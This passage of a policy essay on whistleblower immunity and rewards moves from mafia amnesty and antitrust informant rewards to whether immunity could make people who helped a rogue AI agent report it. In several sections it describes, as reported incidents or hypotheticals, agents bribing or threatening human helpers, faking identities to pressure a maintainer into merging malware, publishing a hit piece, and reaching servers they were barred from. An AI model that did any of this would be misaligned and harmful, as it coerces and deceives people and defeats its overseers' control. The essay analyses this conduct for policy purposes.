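Damages fall mainly on companies, so an employee who reports is more likely to lose his job than to pay them. American law forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report criminal antitrust offences, but it can't make other firms in the same trade hire someone who informed on his last employer.

Mafia members who inform risk their lives. A 1991 Italian law increased the penalties for mafia members but offered full or partial amnesty to those whose information led to further prosecutions or exposed corrupt officials. A second law that year set up a protection programme for informants in danger. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2013) report in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* that few mafiosi had followed Tommaso Buscetta in informing before these laws, and that over a thousand have done so since.

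The model has a boss who gives orders and a soldier who carries them out. The soldier compares his expected punishment if he stays silent with the punishment that remains after an amnesty plus the harm from retaliation. Suppose his sentence would be as bad for him as losing 100. If he has a 60 per cent chance of conviction when he stays silent, his expected loss from silence is 60. The table gives the smallest concession that would make him talk. Full amnesty is worth 100, so any concession above 100 has to include a reward.

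| | Retaliation cost of 20 | Retaliation cost of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of conviction if silent | 60 | 120 |
| 30% chance of conviction if silent | 90 | 150 |

Amnesty also has a drawback in the model, because the boss can pay less to a recruit who knows he can later bargain his way out of prison. Acconcia and colleagues find that the best amnesty balances this against the greater risk to the boss. It should be larger where courts are weak, revenge is severe or members are very loyal to one another. If two soldiers commit the crime together, a smaller amnesty may be enough, because each fears that the other will talk.

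To test whether the Italian laws reduced crime, the researchers counted murders. The police discover nearly all murders, so these figures avoid the main difficulty with cartel records. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991 and fell to 119 by 2007. They fell in four provinces with different mafia groups, so the end of a single gang war is unlikely to explain the drop. Robberies and kidnappings, which the mafias seldom carry out, rose during the 1990s.

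Informants give their information to prosecutors, not the police, so the number of prosecutions for each crime the police report is a rough measure of how useful informants are. This ratio rose for mafia membership in 1992 and later reached about 2, while it stayed around 1 for ordinary criminal gangs, whose members couldn't get the amnesty.

These results suggest that the laws worked, but they can't show how much of the change came from amnesty. Penalties rose at the same time, and Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that the state may have put more resources into fighting the mafia. In January 1992, the courts also confirmed the convictions from Buscetta's great trial in Palermo, which would have weakened the Sicilian mafia under any amnesty rules. A fall in murders also doesn't necessarily mean a fall in crime, since a gang that has beaten its rivals may earn more while killing fewer people.

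In the ten judicial districts where the mafias were strongest, fewer members turned informant between 2000 and 2007 when courts acquitted a larger share of mafia defendants. Informants help to secure convictions, so causation could run the other way, but the result held when the researchers tried to allow for this. The result agrees with the table and with the cartel models, in which immunity is worth little to someone who expects to escape punishment anyway.

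Witness protection reduces what a reporter stands to lose by talking. If it cut the loss from retaliation from 80 to 20, the soldier in the table would need 60 less in return for talking, and partial amnesty would be enough where even full amnesty had failed. *Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the study, likewise found that the best amnesty depends on how well protection works. Because Italy introduced amnesty and protection together, its record can't show what either would have achieved alone.

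Protection often includes housing, health insurance and a regular income as well as safety, but it does much less to overcome loyalty. At the end of 2008, only 95 of the 833 former accomplices in the programme came from the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. It recruits mainly among blood relatives, so a member who testified would usually be sending his own family to prison. Several of the most powerful bosses, including Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, also refused to cooperate despite multiple life sentences, claiming that they were protecting their status as men of honour.

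### Keeping the informant's identity uncertain

A new identity is useful once criminals know who informed on them, but an authority may also be able to keep them from finding out. Chassang and Padró I Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study a wrongdoer who threatens to punish a possible informant if the authority takes action against him. If the authority acts only when it receives a report, any action reveals that she informed. An authority that responds too readily to reports will therefore stop receiving them. It has to act in some cases without a report and take no action on some of the reports it receives.

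Suppose a builder rigs bids and his bookkeeper knows it. He would lose 100 from an investigation, and she would gain 40. He can threaten to sack her if investigators come, which would make each of them lose 50. If the authority investigates every report but never investigates without one, she would lose 10 overall by reporting, so she stays silent. The authority then never investigates the builder, so he loses nothing by making the threat because he never has to sack her.

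Now suppose the authority investigates 30 per cent of unreported builders and 40 per cent of reported ones. If the builder threatens the bookkeeper, she stays silent, but investigators still come 30 per cent of the time. He then has to sack her without knowing whether she informed, because otherwise the threat would be empty. He loses 45 on average (0.3 × 150). If he makes no threat, she reports him, but he loses only 40 on average (0.4 × 100), so he is better off not threatening her.

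Under this method, the authority ignores six in ten accurate reports and has to investigate many honest builders. Laws against retaliation would reduce this waste. If sacking the bookkeeper cost the builder 200, the authority could act on three-quarters of reports, and the builder would still not benefit from the threat.

The result is theoretical, and it suits some cases better than others. A tip that leads investigators to forged invoices may never have to be disclosed in court, but an accomplice's evidence is often what he saw and did, which he has to give under his own name. Random checks are more practical for small bribes. When Zubair Bhatti phoned land buyers at random in Jhang, a clerk had less reason to assume that a particular customer had complained.

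### The American reward for informants

A whistleblower reward can make up for losses that the law can't prevent. In the builders' example, a modest reward made each man report even if he trusted the other. The Justice Department announced the first American rewards for antitrust informants on 8 July 2025. An informant can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money collected if his information leads to criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million.

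The crime must also affect the Postal Service, because the scheme relies on a law that lets the Postal Service pay informants, as the National Law Review explains. Daniel Glad of the Antitrust Division said that mailing invoices or payments could be enough, according to Axinn's *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter, 2026 Edition* (2026). The Postal Service has a reason to interpret the condition broadly, since it receives part of the fine.

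The first reward went to someone who reported a fraud in online auctions of used cars. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes how EBLOCK, an auction company, bought another platform in November 2020 and didn't immediately stop a conspiracy there. Employees of the platform and a second company agreed on the most that either would bid for certain cars, and they looked at other buyers' confidential bids. When they resold the cars, they pushed up the price with fake bids, which their software placed in the names of real dealers without the dealers' consent.

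The conspiracy lasted until February 2022 and involved about $16 million worth of cars. EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, and the Division announced a $1 million reward on 29 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout* points out that the reward is slightly more than 30 per cent of the fine, and that the Division didn't explain how it calculated the amount.

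Smaller cases would pay much less. A $1 million fine would bring the informant $150,000 to $300,000, or one to two years' income for a manager earning $150,000. That may be poor compensation if he never works in the industry again. The Division can also decide to pay nothing.

Officials say the scheme has been a great success. Mondaq's *Special Delivery* (2026) quotes Omeed Assefi, then a senior official in the Division, who described a "frenzy of people coming forward" and said that criminal antitrust cases without a whistleblower were becoming rare. But he was promoting the scheme, and he didn't say how many reports there were or how many were useful. The Division filed 24 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2024, according to Axinn, but the scheme existed for only half of 2025, and most cases take longer than six months to prepare. Assefi expected more rewards within weeks or months, but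 no second reward appears to have followed by October 2026.

That month the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate scheme for fraud informants, which pays part of the reward once a tip leads to criminal charges. Viviani (2026), in *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*, reports that the scheme covers certain healthcare offences and fraud against government programmes. It doesn't apply to cartels, but it addresses a weakness of the antitrust scheme, under which an informant may lose his salary long before anyone pays a fine.

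### When an employee reports before his employer

An employee who reports a cartel for a reward can prevent his employer from getting immunity. Suppose two companies have fixed prices and each faces a fine of $5 million. If an employee reports first, neither company can get Type A leniency, because the Division has already heard of the cartel. If both pay in full, the employee can receive between $1.5 million and $3 million. If he instead tells his employer and the company confesses at once, it pays no fine. The Division may then regard his information as old and pay him nothing.

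He therefore has good reason to go straight to the Division, and Axinn note that the scheme doesn't require him to report inside the company first. Even when he and his employer both want the cartel to end, their interests conflict, because the employer could still apply for Type B leniency. If it succeeded, his reward would halve, since only the other company's fine would be left to pay him from.

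This competition should make companies confess sooner, as the Division intends. A company can't safely spend months discussing a suspicious email if the clerk who found it could become a millionaire by reporting it. But employees may also warn their companies less often, which would make it harder for companies to stop a cartel early.

A reward based on the fine could tempt an informant to delay reporting, since fines tend to grow as a cartel sells more. The rule that his information must be new to the authorities limits this temptation, because he could lose the reward if a colleague reports first.

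### False reports and guilty informants

The American scheme pays nothing for an accusation alone. According to Crowell & Moring's *Antitrust Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2025), the informant must know the facts independently, and the authorities must not have them from another source. He is paid only if they recover at least $1 million, so an invented cartel is unlikely to earn him anything. Exaggeration is a greater danger, since an informant on a real cartel gains if investigators believe it was larger or lasted longer. The new fraud scheme is riskier in this respect because it pays some of the money before a court has tested the evidence.

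Asking for several accusers is not always a good safeguard. In a preliminary paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) model witnesses who fear retaliation. They find that reports can become almost worthless as evidence if a conviction brings a severe penalty and the court combines accusations about different offences to decide whether the defendant committed at least one. The Italian figures don't show how common false accusations are, because a rise in prosecutions could include cases against innocent people whom informants named to earn amnesty.

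Informants who took part in the crime are in a weaker position than other witnesses. The Division considers an informant's role when deciding whether to reward him and how much to pay. Crowell & Moring also warns that reporting through the reward scheme does not provide the protection of leniency. A sales director who fixed prices could therefore give prosecutors the evidence to convict him. To be protected from prosecution, he would also have to qualify under the separate leniency policy for individuals.

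Buccirossi and Spagnolo would pay accomplices, while the American scheme mainly pays people who saw the crime but didn't commit it. This avoids paying criminals and can still put pressure on them. If the bookkeeper might report the builders for a reward, each builder faces a higher risk of discovery, which makes leniency more attractive to both. But the builders can reduce that risk by keeping the agreement secret from her, and if only they know about it, there is no innocent witness to pay.

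## Reporting routes open to people who have helped an AI

If an AI system gets people to commit a crime while pursuing aims that neither its developer nor its operator authorised, those people may keep quiet about it because they are guilty themselves.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that can act on its own through software tools, pays a technician at an AI company to open a server the agent isn't allowed to use. The technician has probably committed a computer crime, and the agent has his messages and the record of the payment. No court can punish the agent, so he doesn't share guilt with it, but he does share guilt with any colleague who helped him.

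### Three kinds of helper

The technician is a knowing helper if he understands that he is breaking the law for a machine. He may do it for money, or because he sympathises with the system.

Somebody else might open the server because he thinks a human is giving the orders, for example if the agent poses as the head of IT. His guilt then depends more on what he knows about the task than on whether he knows the sender is an AI. If he thinks the head of IT approved the access, he has made an honest mistake and has probably committed no crime. If he thinks a human thief is paying him, he is as guilty as if he knew the thief was a program.

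A helper may also act under threat. The agent might threaten to have him hurt, get him fired or reveal something he has done.

A deceived technician may later learn that the messages he received came from an AI agent. He is still innocent, but he becomes an accomplice if he then takes money for a second favour, and the agent could use the first favour to frighten him into it. He may also keep quiet because he wrongly believes he has already committed a crime, in which case a lawyer would help him more than immunity would.

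### What AI systems have done so far

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has documented an agent that put sustained pressure on real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

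In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had wrongly linked the project to its exercise because the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in records on the agent's test system.

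A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir and posted from a second account, posing as a user who had independently checked the change. Demir didn't know he was arguing with software and began to doubt his own judgment, until he ran the code in isolation. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agent believed the exercise was fictional. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. If the maintainer had approved the code, he would have been a deceived helper who had committed no crime, so the agent would have gained no hold over him.

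Another agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing graphs. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent published an attack on his character after he rejected its code, and tried to shame him into accepting it. The Decoder reports that the agent searched his past contributions for material to support a charge of hypocrisy. An operator later came forward, so it is unclear how much of this a person directed. A blackmailer would also start by searching someone's past, but Shambaugh had only rejected some code.

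Agents have also hired people for lawful work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, put one in charge of a café. When the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, as Fortune (2026) reports. At the company's shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. But Andon Labs had authorised the hiring and formally employs the workers, and people there reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss one of them.

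Less supervised hiring takes place on RentAHuman.ai, a website launched in February 2026 where agents can pay people to do tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 job advertisements publicly visible on one day that month. Software had posted at least 99 of them without using the web page meant for people. Some were for help with fraud, impersonation or getting past security checks. The median pay was $25 per worker.

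Workers on the site had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used software. Many of the posters that used software may have been human, since people can also use it to post advertisements. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse but only suggestive evidence of agents acting by themselves. They also found little evidence that the work was done, because 35 of the 37 advertisements marked as completed showed no worker hired.

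Fortune (2026) reports an unproven allegation of a far more serious crime. In a lawsuit, a father claims that Google's chatbot Gemini guided his son, Jonathan Gavalas, on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami airport and destroy all records and witnesses. He alleges that his son's delusions worsened and ended in suicide. The claim concerns a chatbot's influence on a vulnerable man rather than the use of his guilt to keep him quiet.

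None of these incidents involves a person whose guilt kept him silent about an AI system. It is unclear whether such a case is on record elsewhere, and the helper would have good reason to hide it. Agents have deceived, pressured and hired people. It is an inference that an agent could combine these methods to draw someone into a crime and then rely on his silence.

### Protection from an employer

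Whistleblower laws mainly stop employers from punishing staff who report wrongdoing. An employee fired for reporting can typically sue for money or to get the job back. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no general federal law protects private-sector employees in the United States, so protection depends largely on state law. California matters most because most developers of the leading models have their headquarters there.

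California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, added protection for staff at companies that develop the most advanced models. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It was still before Congress in mid-2026, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers.

| | Who is covered | What may be reported | To whom |
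|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 (in force) | Public and private employees in California | A breach of any federal, state or local law | A government agency, or someone inside the company |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Employees of advanced AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with it |
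| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees of AI companies | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a breach of the law | Government officials, or someone inside the company |

SB 53 would probably not protect the technician unless his job included managing safety risks. He would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was large enough. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's escape from its developer's control is one of those ways, so his story might qualify, but unauthorised access to one server falls far short of harm on that scale.

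The older California statute suits him better, because it covers any employee who reports any breach of the law. But an AI system can't commit a crime, so the breach he can most easily report is his own. The statute would stop his employer from sacking him for making the report, but not for opening the server.

Courts may find it hard to tell whether an employee was dismissed for his report or for the wrongdoing he admitted in it. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that once an employee shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the employer should have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. This is usually hard to prove, but an employer could do so fairly easily if the employee had confessed to a crime against the company.

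A worker whom an agent hires through a website is in a worse position, because the AI company doesn't employ him. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to contractors, consultants, outside safety testers and people who help a whistleblower, but this list would still leave out most strangers who do a single job for an agent. Protection from dismissal would do little for them in any case, because they have no job at the company to lose.

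Anonymous reporting would help more people. SB 53 requires large developers to offer their safety staff an anonymous internal channel, and Ganz and Koch want staff to be able to report anonymously to authorities too. But anonymity protects a witness better than an accomplice, because investigators who examined the agent's records would probably find the technician's messages.

These laws respond to contracts that stopped staff from speaking about their employers. In 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI later dropped the threat. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that OpenAI's promises didn't change the law that had allowed such contracts, whereas the federal bill would make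 the contracts unenforceable against protected reports. Kokotajlo needed freedom to speak about his employer and had no crime of his own to confess.

### Immunity for the report but not for the crime

American law gives whistleblowers one narrow immunity. Since 2016, people have faced no criminal or civil liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The technician could therefore show prosecutors confidential server records to prove what the agent did, but he would still be liable for opening the server.

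Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from criminal and civil liability "with respect to protected disclosures". Read naturally, this too covers only the act of reporting, not the reporter's earlier crimes. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people from liability for obtaining the information they report, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, and explicitly leaves liability for unrelated acts to ordinary law. None of these rules gives an accomplice immunity for their own part in the wrongdoing, as antitrust law does for the first cartel member to confess.

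### Guilt when the instigator is not a person

A court can convict a company of price-fixing because a company is a legal person. An AI system is not, but this makes no difference to the guilt of someone who carries out the crime himself. A technician who breaks into a server is guilty of breaking in, whether the request came from a colleague, a stranger or an AI system.

The law is less clear about someone who only helps. A person who lends a burglar his van is normally guilty as an accomplice, but this rule assumes that somebody else committed the crime. If the technician gives an agent a password and the agent then steals money by itself, he may not count as an accomplice, because no other person committed the theft.

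Prosecutors could try to get around this by treating the agent as the technician's tool. The law holds a man responsible for theft if he sends a small child to take a purse, since the child is too young to be guilty. US federal law likewise punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. This approach works well if the technician intended the theft, but badly if he expected the agent only to read some files and it chose to steal, because then he neither planned nor controlled the theft. He might still be guilty of a lesser offence for handing over the password.

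Conspiracy raises a similar difficulty, since it generally requires an agreement between at least two people. American federal courts have held that a defendant who agrees only with an undercover government agent has not conspired with anyone, because the agent never meant to commit the crime. An agreement with a program seems even less likely to count. But two technicians who agreed to help the same program could be conspiring with each other, so a second human helper would make both more exposed to prosecution.

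Other people may share the blame. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that the developers and deployers of rogue agents could be held liable. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that an agent's "autonomy always begins with something a human hands it", such as credentials or tools. This also counts against the technician, who handed over the access.

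A helper who didn't know the task was criminal usually has a good defence, since most serious crimes require knowledge or intent. But he can't rely on that defence if he suspected the truth and avoided asking. A worker paid $25 to open an account in somebody else's name would struggle to convince a court that he saw nothing wrong.

### When a threat excuses the helper

A person who commits a crime because of a threat may plead duress, and is acquitted if the defence succeeds. English and American courts apply it narrowly. The threat must generally be of death or serious injury, to the defendant or someone close to him, and must be imminent. He must have had no reasonable chance to escape or get help, and he must not have put himself in that position, for example by joining a violent gang. English law and most American states don't allow the defence for murder.

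A threat to reveal a secret therefore does not excuse a crime. If the agent threatens to report the technician's first crime unless he commits another, he has no defence to the second, though a judge may give him a shorter sentence. He may have a defence if the agent convinces him that a hired man will attack his wife within minutes, but not if he had the whole weekend to call the police and didn't.

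The defence of duress usually involves a threat from a human, but English courts also accept "duress of circumstances", as when a driver breaks the law to escape attackers. This form depends more on the danger than on who demanded the crime, so it should also cover a danger that a program arranged.

### Bargaining with a prosecutor

A knowing helper has no such defence and can only try to bargain. In the United States, his lawyer would usually approach prosecutors before he admitted anything. He might then tell them what he knew under a written agreement that limited how they could use what he said. If they found his evidence useful, they might agree not to charge him. More often he would plead guilty and testify, and they would ask the judge for a lighter sentence.

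Prosecutors can obtain an order that forces a person who helped an AI to testify. The order bars them from using the testimony, or any evidence it leads them to, against that person. They can still prosecute him with evidence from an independent source, and the developer's records of what the AI did could well provide it.

These bargains depend on having someone else to convict. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a judge can reduce a sentence for cooperation if prosecutors confirm that the defendant gave substantial help in investigating or prosecuting "another person" who has committed an offence. The technician could qualify by giving evidence against a colleague, or against a manager who illegally concealed what the agent was doing. If he acted alone, his evidence might lead only to the agent's shutdown, which doesn't obviously meet the test. Prosecutors could still choose not to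 charge him, and a judge could count his help in his favour when deciding the overall sentence.

English law is more flexible on this point. It allows a shorter sentence for someone who helps the authorities with his own offence or any other, so the technician could qualify even if nobody else was guilty. But he would have to plead guilty and make a written agreement with a prosecutor. English prosecutors can also grant full immunity in writing, though they seldom do. He can't count on a bargain in advance in either country.

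## Whether immunity could turn accomplices against an AI

Nobody appears to have tested whether immunity would make people report an AI system they had helped. The argument that it would relies on an analogy with cartels and bribery, where the accomplice being reported is a rival firm or a corrupt official rather than an AI system.

The closest experiment tested witnesses rather than accomplices. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) had 600 people tell either a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls, at a possible cost to a charity. Another 300 people could pay to flag an instruction, and flagging it sent the instructor's gain to the charity. They flagged unethical instructions more often than mild ones, and it made no difference whether the instruction had gone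 to a human or an AI. People may therefore be as ready to report misconduct when an AI takes part as when only humans do. But these observers had done nothing wrong, so they needed no immunity, and the wrongdoer was the human giving the instructions rather than the AI.

### A penalty that only people can suffer

The strongest argument for immunity is that a person who helps an AI system commit a crime may face the legal penalty alone, because the system can't pay a fine or go to prison. If the technician who opened the server could report the agent without being prosecuted, the agent's copies of his messages would be much less useful for threatening him. He may also have no tie to the agent beyond one night's work, whereas a cartel member with immunity often still shares customers, friends and future contracts with the firms he exposes.

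Immunity would also be easier to defend as fair when the organiser is an AI. A human organiser may go free by naming his helpers. An AI can't claim immunity, so a recruiter could go free this way only if one of the human helpers had recruited the others. A lone helper could also rely more on a published immunity rule than on a bargain with a prosecutor.

At present the helper may be the easiest person to convict. Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that some legal experts see little prospect of criminal charges against companies whose models broke into other firms' systems, because there is no evidence that the companies designed them to. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit a crime. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers who is liable when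 an agent hires people to carry out parts of a crime. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026), Krook examined 20 combinations of person and situation and found the person liable outright in one, liable in ten only with a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness, and not liable in nine.

That could change if Congress passes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that under the act, companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. The technician's employer would then have more to lose from his report and more reason to keep him quiet. But if the law also offered companies leniency, he and his employer might race each other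 to report, as employees and companies already do in American cartel cases.

Basu's proposal to spare people who pay bribes, whether or not they report them, fits the AI case badly. It deters bribery by doubling the official's penalty, but an AI faces no penalty that could be doubled. If the law unconditionally spared people who help an AI commit crimes, nobody would face punishment and the helpers would gain nothing by coming forward. Conditional immunity avoids this problem by sparing only those who report.

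The bribery experiments still offer some guidance on who should get immunity. Sparing the payer increased reports of harassment bribes, but it also increased collusive bribery. A helper under threat from an agent resembles the payer of a harassment bribe, and one who sells his help resembles the payer of a collusive bribe. The case for immunity is therefore stronger for coerced helpers, especially as the defence of duress doesn't cover a threat to reveal a secret, while paid helpers would need stricter conditions.

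### Recruits whose handler is out of reach

Ukraine exempts some people from liability when they work for an instigator it can't easily arrest. Russian intelligence officers recruit Ukrainians, often online, to spy, burn vehicles and attack railways. Under Ukrainian law, a recruit escapes liability if he reports the contact voluntarily and hasn't carried out any tasks, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU exposes Kharkiv resident on cooperation with Russian intelligence*. Otherwise he risks up to 15 years in prison for treason, or a life sentence in some cases.

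The state has kept this promise at least once. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SBU Military CI helps to convict serviceman of Ukrainian Naval Forces* describes how a Russian agent told a serviceman to collect military intelligence. When the serviceman returned to territory under Ukrainian control, he reported his recruitment and refused the task, and a court in Odesa released him from liability.

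A separate rule on terrorist groups goes further because it covers people who took part. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SBU counter-intelligence extracts witness of Russian aggression in Ukraine* explains that the rule exempts members who voluntarily report the group and help to stop it or expose its crimes, unless they organised or led it.

By 2025 the service's chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports of attempted recruitment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*. The authorities had also detained more than 600 people in 18 months. These figures don't show what the exemption achieved, because many of the reports may have come from people who refused at once and had nothing to confess. The treason exemption also doesn't cover recruits who are already guilty. A man who has burned a vehicle can't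 use it, and he is the one who most resembles the technician.

Some recruits wrongly believe they are guilty of a crime. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns* describes Russian operatives who pose as Ukrainian officers and threaten to prosecute people for invented offences, such as buying medicine from Russian websites. The operatives then offer to drop the case if the person carries out an arson attack. Like the deceived technician, these recruits need advice more than immunity, and a hotline could provide it.

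### A lone helper

The figures in this example are invented. A person has helped an AI system by himself and faces a penalty of 100 if caught. If he stays silent, the authorities have a 0.4 chance of catching him, and he gains 20, perhaps because the system keeps paying him. Silence is therefore worth −20, the gain of 20 minus an average penalty of 40.

If he reports, he gives up the 20 and loses 5 to legal fees, time spent and retaliation. Let h be the chance that the state honours its promise of immunity. His payoff from reporting is −5 − 100(1 − h), which is better than −20 only if h is above 0.85. If he loses 15 instead of 5, h has to be above 0.95.

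The table gives the trust in the state that he needs at other chances of detection.

| Chance of detection if he stays silent | h needed if reporting costs 5 | h needed if reporting costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | He never reports | He never reports |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

When the chance of detection is 0.2, silence is worth 0 to a lone helper, so even a perfectly reliable promise of immunity wouldn't persuade him. Unlike the players in the cartel experiments, he has no partner to fear, so whether immunity works depends much more on the authorities' ability to catch him.

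That ability probably varies widely. A company that keeps records of what its agents do could find the technician's messages in a routine review. A stranger who did one job through a website may be much harder to trace.

### Helpers who have never met

Two helpers who know about each other could race to report. Suppose the figures above apply to each, with a reporting cost of 5, and only the first to report gets immunity. As in the builders' example, a report convicts a partner who stayed silent, and a coin toss decides who was first if both report. A helper who thinks his partner has an even chance of reporting will report if h is above about 0.73. If he is sure his partner will report, he will report if h is above 0.5. A helper who suspects his partner may therefore report despite greater doubts about the state.

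But people who work for the same AI system may never hear of one another. Each then thinks he is alone, and the threshold goes back to 0.85. Some may not know they are part of a crime. Krook gives the example of workers who each do something lawful that forms part of an unlawful plan. These workers face no penalty that immunity could remove, and they need information about the plan instead.

*Kotteakos v United States* (1946) involved a human version of this arrangement, in which one broker had helped many borrowers to obtain loans by making false statements. The Supreme Court held that the borrowers had not joined a single conspiracy, because nothing connected them except the broker. If courts took the same view of an AI system's helpers, each would be the first to report his own separate crime. All of them could get immunity, but none would need to report before the others.

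Legislators could start a race to report by reserving immunity for the first person to report a particular AI system. The authorities would then have to tell helpers that there might be others. For example, if the authorities suspected that an agent had been hiring people through a website, the site could warn everyone who had accepted work from the same account.

The drawback is that someone a helper had never heard of could report first and get the immunity instead, and the helper could not judge that risk. This might keep him from approaching the authorities at all. Giving later reporters a reduced sentence would reassure him, but, like the European discounts, it would also make waiting safer.

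### Whether the state can keep its promise

A helper may have good reasons to think h is low. The agent, its developer and the server it attacked may be in three different countries, and a promise from prosecutors in one wouldn't normally bind prosecutors in the others. The offence may also be so unusual that his lawyer can't point to a similar case in which the state kept its promise.

Part of the answer is to publish fixed conditions, as the American reform of 1993 did. Prosecutors could also let a helper's lawyer ask whether immunity was available without naming the client, and then confirm it in writing. Crimes that cross borders would require agreements between countries. Publishing cases in which the state kept its promise, as Ukraine does, should gradually raise h, but the first few helpers would have to come forward without that reassurance.

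The state may also fail to protect an accomplice from revenge if he comes forward. A new address can hide a witness from a gang, but it does less to protect him from someone who could publish his private messages. In the Kharkiv case, Russian officers had threatened the recruit's relatives in Russia, whom Ukraine could hardly protect.

Witness protection, rewards and bans on dismissal would each reduce or offset some of this cost. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) names two tasks for any whistleblower programme, attracting tips and processing them. These measures help to attract tips. Processing also affects h, because an office with too few investigators for its tips may leave a helper waiting months to learn whether he has immunity.

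### Money, shame and many copies

Immunity doesn't replace the income a helper gives up by reporting. Money seems to be the main motive of the Ukrainian saboteurs, and it may matter just as much to people who work for an AI. In the illustration, a reward of 20, paid only if the state also honours its promise of immunity, lowers the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.71.

Rewards are harder to fund than in a cartel case because an AI system pays no fine. Unless the law fines the developer or operator, the state would have to use public funds or fine other helpers. *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, an essay about a different problem, describes a hypothetical $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI, paid to whoever reports them. The essay predicts that large groups would be especially fragile, since a single informer could collect a payment for every colleague. This would not fund a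 reward for a lone helper, who has no colleagues to fine.

People may feel less responsible, and so less ashamed, when a machine takes part in a crime. That could make them readier to confess afterwards, but also readier to commit the crime. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which people could leave a task to an AI and profit from its dishonesty. When they only had to set the AI a goal, more than 84 per cent behaved dishonestly. However, the participants were giving orders to the AI, and people who take orders from one may feel differently.

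No law can remove the shame of having worked for a machine, but the authorities could keep a helper's name confidential for as long as possible, or let him go first to a lawyer or an independent office rather than the police. Neither step would do much to persuade a helper who believes in the system's aims, much like the mafia bosses who refused every offer. The authorities would probably have to offer immunity to someone less committed.

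A report may also fail to stop the system. A cartel usually ends if prosecutors convict every member, but an AI system may run in many copies, and the helper may know about only one. If he thinks his report will change nothing, he has less reason to take the risk, and he may expect the remaining copies to retaliate.

How serious this is depends partly on who controls the copies. A developer that runs them all on its own computers can suspend or change the model everywhere after one credible report, but nobody can recall a model that anyone can download. A report can still reveal which accounts and passwords the agent used, what damage it did, and who else may have helped. Immunity should therefore depend on whether the helper told the truth and cooperated fully, which he can control, not on whether the authorities shut the system down.

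### Immunity promised in advance

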